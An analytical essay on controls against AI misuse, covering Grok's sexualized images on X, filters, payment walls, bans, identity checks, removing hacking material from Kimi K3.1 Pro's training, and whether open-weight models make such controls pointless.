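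The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X from 29 December to 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualized, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The definition of sexualized included swimwear, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the people pictured had consented, so not all of these images were sexual deepfakes.

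According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), about half of Grok's images on X in the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, just as xAI was adding technical limits on top of its earlier paywall, the share had fallen below 10%. A paywall should reduce the number of images without changing the share that is sexualized, unless paying users want different pictures. The fall suggests that a filter was already working by then, though some users may have become more cautious after the public outcry.

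The improvement was limited to X. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images. A filter on one service does little to protect victims if the same company offers a less restricted version elsewhere.

The Delft study showed in February and March that the filter on X also let some requests through. Fontana and colleagues recommend that safeguards assess the whole conversation, including the original photograph, because an edit that is harmless in one picture can be abusive in another.

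A researcher judged that 1,117 of the conversations their own detector flagged were harmless. Those mistakes were only 2.3% of the harmless conversations but 42% of everything flagged. A user who is wrongly refused has to rephrase or go without a picture, which is annoying but tolerable. The same error rate would be much harder to defend if each flag led to a ban.

Filters work worst when harmful and harmless requests look the same. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from someone the network's owner has hired to test its security. A fraudulent email can read much like ordinary marketing. In these cases, making a filter stricter mostly means blocking more legitimate requests along with the harmful ones, and the company needs to know more about who is asking.

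### Payment walls

A payment wall is a stronger obstacle to someone who wants one image than to someone who wants hundreds. If a subscription costs $10, that is $10 an image for a person who makes one sexual deepfake and five cents an image for a person who makes 200. Some nudify sites charge as little as $1 an image, so the first person may go there instead, but the subscription is still cheaper for the second.

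X originally offered Grok's image tools free with daily limits. When it began charging for them, the separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics called the move "insulting" and "not effective". According to an audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, the company was now earning money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

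Requests to undress women later fell, but nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the payment wall, because the technical limits followed within days. The payment wall did not stop the 839 accounts in the Delft sample, which got their images after it was in place.

Evidence from booters is more encouraging, since most vDOS customers who could no longer use PayPal did not switch to Bitcoin. An inconvenient payment method can deter people who were already willing to pay. Requiring payment also strengthens other controls, because banned users lose money each time they have to buy a new subscription, and a bank card is harder to replace than an email address.

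A payment wall excludes people who can't pay, including students and users in poorer countries, so it suits an optional feature with a high rate of misuse better than it suits a general chatbot.

### Account bans

Bans target repeat misuse. In the Grok data, banning each account after its first confirmed case would have prevented at most 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%, even if detection were instant and nobody returned with a new account. Banning after the second confirmed case would have prevented at most 517, or 34%. This would allow 170 more cases but protect some people from losing an account because of one mistaken flag.

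Imperfect detection can still be useful against the heaviest users. Suppose X caught each case with a probability of only 20% and banned the account at once. A ban would typically come after about five cases. Bans would prevent about 264 of the 309 cases from the nine busiest accounts, but only about 120 of the 548 from the other repeat accounts. In total, they would prevent about a quarter of all cases.

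X can see all of Grok's conversations, not just a sample, so banning each account after its true first case might have prevented a larger share.

If half of the banned misusers immediately opened new accounts and carried on as before, the figure would fall from 687 to about 340. The Bangladeshi producer of fake news who rotated 29 accounts would have treated the loss of one as routine. Bans also don't stop someone who needs to succeed only once, unless the company notices them preparing.

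Wrongful bans harm legitimate users, and Anthropic reversed tens of thousands of them in the first half of 2026. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking for a pattern across many outputs before investigating a user or reducing access. This is fairer than acting on a single ambiguous request, and it still catches the people responsible for most repeated misuse.

### Identity checks and trusted access

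Banks have to run identity checks on their customers, known as "know your customer" checks, and AI companies already do some of this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of measures for governing AI systems in use, notes that Anthropic collects identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances. An identity check can deter a casual misuser who would act only anonymously, and it makes a ban harder to evade.

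Screening is much less effective at finding a determined actor among ordinary users. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, of whom one in a million, or 1,200 people, is a determined actor. A screen that correctly flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 1,188 determined actors and about 1.2 million ordinary users.

| | Determined actors | Other users |
|---|---|---|
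| Total | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged | 1,188 | About 1.2 million |
| Not flagged | 12 | About 1.199 billion |

There would be about 1,200 correct flags and 1.2 million false ones, so only one flag in a thousand would identify a determined actor. If each flag took an hour to investigate, checking them all would take 600 people a year. These error rates are very optimistic, since many people who plan an attack have no record that distinguishes them from anyone else.

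The screen flags far fewer innocent people if the company uses it only on people who ask for a particular dangerous ability. Suppose 100,000 people apply for detailed help with dangerous viruses, including all 1,200 determined actors. The same screen would flag 1,188 of the actors and only 99 innocent people. If only one of the 100,000 were a determined actor, the screen would still flag only about 100 innocent people, few enough for the company to investigate.

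This is the main argument for trusted access, in which most people use a limited version of a model and approved users get more. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes such a system for people who defend computer networks. An organization would apply, and the developer or a third party would check its legal status, its security and sometimes its staff's backgrounds. For the riskiest models, users might have to work at secured terminals in a controlled building.

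*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) extends the idea to AI in general. Small models for learning would be as open as possible, while more capable models would require more registration, identity checks and monitoring. Both papers are proposals, so neither measures how many misusers such checks would stop.

Some companies decide which customers to check based on how much they use a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's plan to screen customers who need a lot of output and to cap how often people can make requests. A cap limits how many harmful acts each person can commit, which could matter a lot if ready-made agents let someone launch dozens of attacks with an hour's effort. But someone who needs only one good answer about a weapon will never reach the cap. The reviewers gave Nvidia 0% for evidence that its containment measures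 would be sufficient.

Identity checks also can't detect a change of intention. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender was a professional with a government job, the kind of person who would pass a check for trusted access. Approved users therefore still need some monitoring.

### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to build a model that is bad at the harmful task. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, because the developer can't refuse requests or ban users once the model is running on someone else's computer.

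In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training text and from the practice environments where it learns by trial and error, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

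| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

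Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend what freely available models can do, which is a more modest aim than making the model safe. The danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. By its own test Moonshot succeeded, because DeepSeek's model was already better in this area than the released version, while the version without the cuts would have set a new record.

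Legitimate users seem to lose little. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a coding test, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Without a coding score for the uncut version, though, we cannot tell how much ability the cuts removed. Security professionals also lose some help, since finding a flaw is often the first step in fixing it.

A test score also doesn't measure how many misusers gave up. A drop from 90.5% to 81% hardly matters to someone who will attack any vulnerable company, because they can move on to another when the model fails. The drop matters more to someone with little skill who wants to get into one particular system.

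Image models provide evidence about what people do. Stability AI trained the first versions of its open-weight model Stable Diffusion on web images that included a lot of pornography, then filtered out adult content for version 2.0 in November 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counted the adapted versions on the model-sharing site Civitai that were tagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work.

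| Model family | Adult content in training | Adapted models tagged as adult | Adult models per other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL, the next generation | Apparently included again | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The number of adult models fell by 99.5% between the first two generations, mostly because hobbyists made far fewer models of any kind with version 2. The ratio in the last column fell by only about 60%. Some hobbyists said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce sexual images, and others complained that it was poor at celebrities and artistic styles. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in design or taste may also have contributed to the drop.

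The count is reasonable evidence that filtering makes a model less attractive for sexual deepfakes, although it covers all adult content, much of which may show invented or consenting people. After the backlash, though, Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on adult content. A developer that filters when others don't can lose users to them.

Filtering training data doesn't always work, either. Alibaba said it had filtered inappropriate content from the data for its open-weight video model Wan 2.1, but the Wan family accounted for 62% of the adult video models that Kamachee and colleagues found in searches of Civitai and a related archive. Alibaba published too little about its method for anyone to tell what went wrong.

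Filtering training data mainly stops people who would have used the original model unchanged. A skilled person can train the model further to restore the missing ability, and if they share the result, casual misusers can use it without any skill. So the benefit of filtering depends heavily on whether skilled people share retrained models.

### Withholding the weights

Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that American laboratories generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, so users can talk to these models but can't get a copy of them. Refusals, bans and identity checks all depend on this arrangement.

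When OpenAI released DALL-E 2, one of the first modern image generators, in 2022, it kept the model on its own servers, filtered its training data and suspended suspicious users. Researchers could still get some sexual content out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it to make sexual deepfakes of individuals on a large scale. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came out a few months later with open weights, and versions of it became the standard tools for making such deepfakes. The two models also differed in their training data, so open weights were probably not the only reason for the difference in misuse. Withholding weights achieves little if the company doesn't use the control it keeps, as Grok shows.

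How much withholding a model's weights hinders determined hackers depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3 in 2026, and it scored 32% on the ExploitBench benchmark, the best result for an open-weight model at the time. TechInformed reports that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in 41 tasks based on part of the Chrome browser. The most capable comparison models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. The American closed models were tested with their safeguards switched off, so these results show the capabilities their developers were holding back. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

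The gap can close quickly. On Moonshot's separate test, the company's open models rose from 33.3% to 81% in one generation. Withholding weights therefore gives software companies time, perhaps only months, to repair flaws before every attacker has the same help. The delay does little against sexual deepfakes, which have no equivalent of a software repair.

### How the best control depends on who does the harm

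A control that works well against one kind of misuser can be nearly useless against another, even if both kinds would do the same total harm. Three invented populations illustrate this, each of which would do 10,000 units of harm if nobody intervened.

A small friction, such as a fee or a login, stops 60% of people acting on impulse, 5% of heavy users and 1% of determined actors. The company detects 20% of acts and immediately bans the people responsible, who never return. A restriction reserves one dangerous ability for approved users and stops 80% of the determined actors who want that ability. The table shows the average harm each control prevents.

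| Who does the harm | Small friction | Ban | Restriction of one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, one act each, 1 unit per act | 6,000 | 0 | Impractical, because ordinary users need the same ability |
| 100 people, 100 acts each, 1 unit per act | 500 | 9,500 | Impractical, for the same reason |
| 1 person, one act, 10,000 units | 100 | 0 | 8,000 |

The percentages are guesses, but the pattern would hold even if they changed a lot. Bans can't prevent a first act, so they fail completely in the first and third rows. Friction works well when many people have only a weak wish to do harm. Restriction does more good than harm when a single success would be catastrophic and few people have a legitimate need for the ability.

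Misuse of Grok is a mixture of the first two rows, so X needs both an effective filter and bans. The filter matters more because it can also prevent first cases of misuse.

Help with biological weapons belongs in the last row. A fee would make almost no difference to someone prepared to spend months in a laboratory, and a ban after a successful attack would come too late. It makes sense to restrict the few abilities that would help most, and to accept that this will delay some approved scientists. Someone with a perfect AI-written plan would still need physical materials, and Anderljung and Hazell add that controls on those may matter even more. For chemical weapons, they suggest that companies that make chemicals to order should screen customers' requests.

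Cybercrime is harder to place because it involves unskilled people, professional gangs and governments, and because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filters and bans can reduce the volume of crude attacks, while trusted access could give defenders the strongest tools first. None of these controls is likely to stop a government that can build or run its own models.

### The objection that open models make controls pointless

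Critics argue that restricting one system is useless when people can download another. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Monet*. On eight sites, they found 23,947 image models advertised by their makers for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict. About 41% had copies on more than one site, and 12% remained available after the site that first hosted them banned them. When Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, a large number of models appeared on an archive site the next day.

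These figures overstate the supply of sexual deepfakes. Wang and colleagues count copies and versions separately, and their definition of harm includes copyright infringement and ordinary adult content. Only 935 of the models, about 4%, advertised the likeness of a real person. The 12% also doesn't measure how often bans fail, because the researchers couldn't collect models that had disappeared completely.

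Another case suggests that removal can reduce supply considerably. Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from payment companies. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to another large site, where some stayed for nearly five months. These were only about a seventh of the almost 35,000 that researchers had counted at the end of 2024. More copies may exist in private collections, which a casual misuser would have trouble finding.

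Kamachee and colleagues call the objection the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that controls can work without being universal. They cite research on online piracy, which found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14% even though pirated copies still existed. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill, and an extra obstacle may stop them.

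The piracy comparison is imperfect because a frustrated pirate can buy the film legally, while a sexual deepfake has no legal version. The lack of a legal alternative could make people give up more readily or search harder. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity on other forums did not fall after MrDeepFakes closed, so the reply is more convincing for controls that affect many suppliers at once. It fails for a determined actor if an equally capable model is freely available. The only options then are to make the next open model less dangerous or to strengthen defences outside AI.

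### Privacy, research and concentrated power

Identity checks and logs create records of what people ask AI systems, which can include details about their health, politics and relationships. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days on its standard service. Some OpenAI customers can arrange for the company to keep nothing. Short retention limits the damage from a leak, but it also hides slow preparation, because a 30-day log covers only the last month of an eight-month plot.

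The best way to limit the privacy risk of identity checks is to collect less from most people. A company has little reason to demand a passport from someone who wants help with a cover letter, and much more reason to check someone who wants unrestricted help with virology. The people who are checked would still be at risk if their data leaked. Stalkerware companies have repeatedly leaked customer lists, and a leaked list of people with access to dangerous biological tools could be valuable to a criminal.

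Legitimate researchers may also lose access, which Anderljung and Hazell warn would weaken society's ability to understand AI's limits and effects. For example, after X refused to share data, the Delft team collected its sample in a way that probably broke the site's rules. Strict enforcement of those rules would have prevented a study that provides some of the best evidence about who misuses Grok.

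*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would give auditors and safety testers a separate form of access at every level above the most basic. Anderljung and Hazell suggest blocking the most toxic results from drug-discovery systems that could also design poisons, but letting antidote researchers apply to see those results. Such arrangements help people at established institutions most. An independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them could wait a long time or get no access, so companies would need clear criteria and a way to appeal.

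The objection about power is the hardest to answer. If a few companies or governments decide who can use the most capable AI, they can favour their allies and handicap competitors or critics. Kamachee and colleagues, who want stronger safeguards, still list wider distribution of power as a benefit of open-weight models. Moonshot makes the related argument that open weights let more organizations check their own software for flaws.

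An outside body could run the checks, as *Asymmetry by Design* allows, and courts or regulators could review refusals. Neither would help much if the government were the misuser, as with the surveillance system built for Mali's intelligence service. Restricting only a few abilities gives less power to whoever controls access. The case for restriction is strongest for help with pandemic viruses, where very few people need the ability and one mistake could kill millions. It is much weaker for ordinary coding or image editing, where restriction would give a few companies power over many people's daily work.
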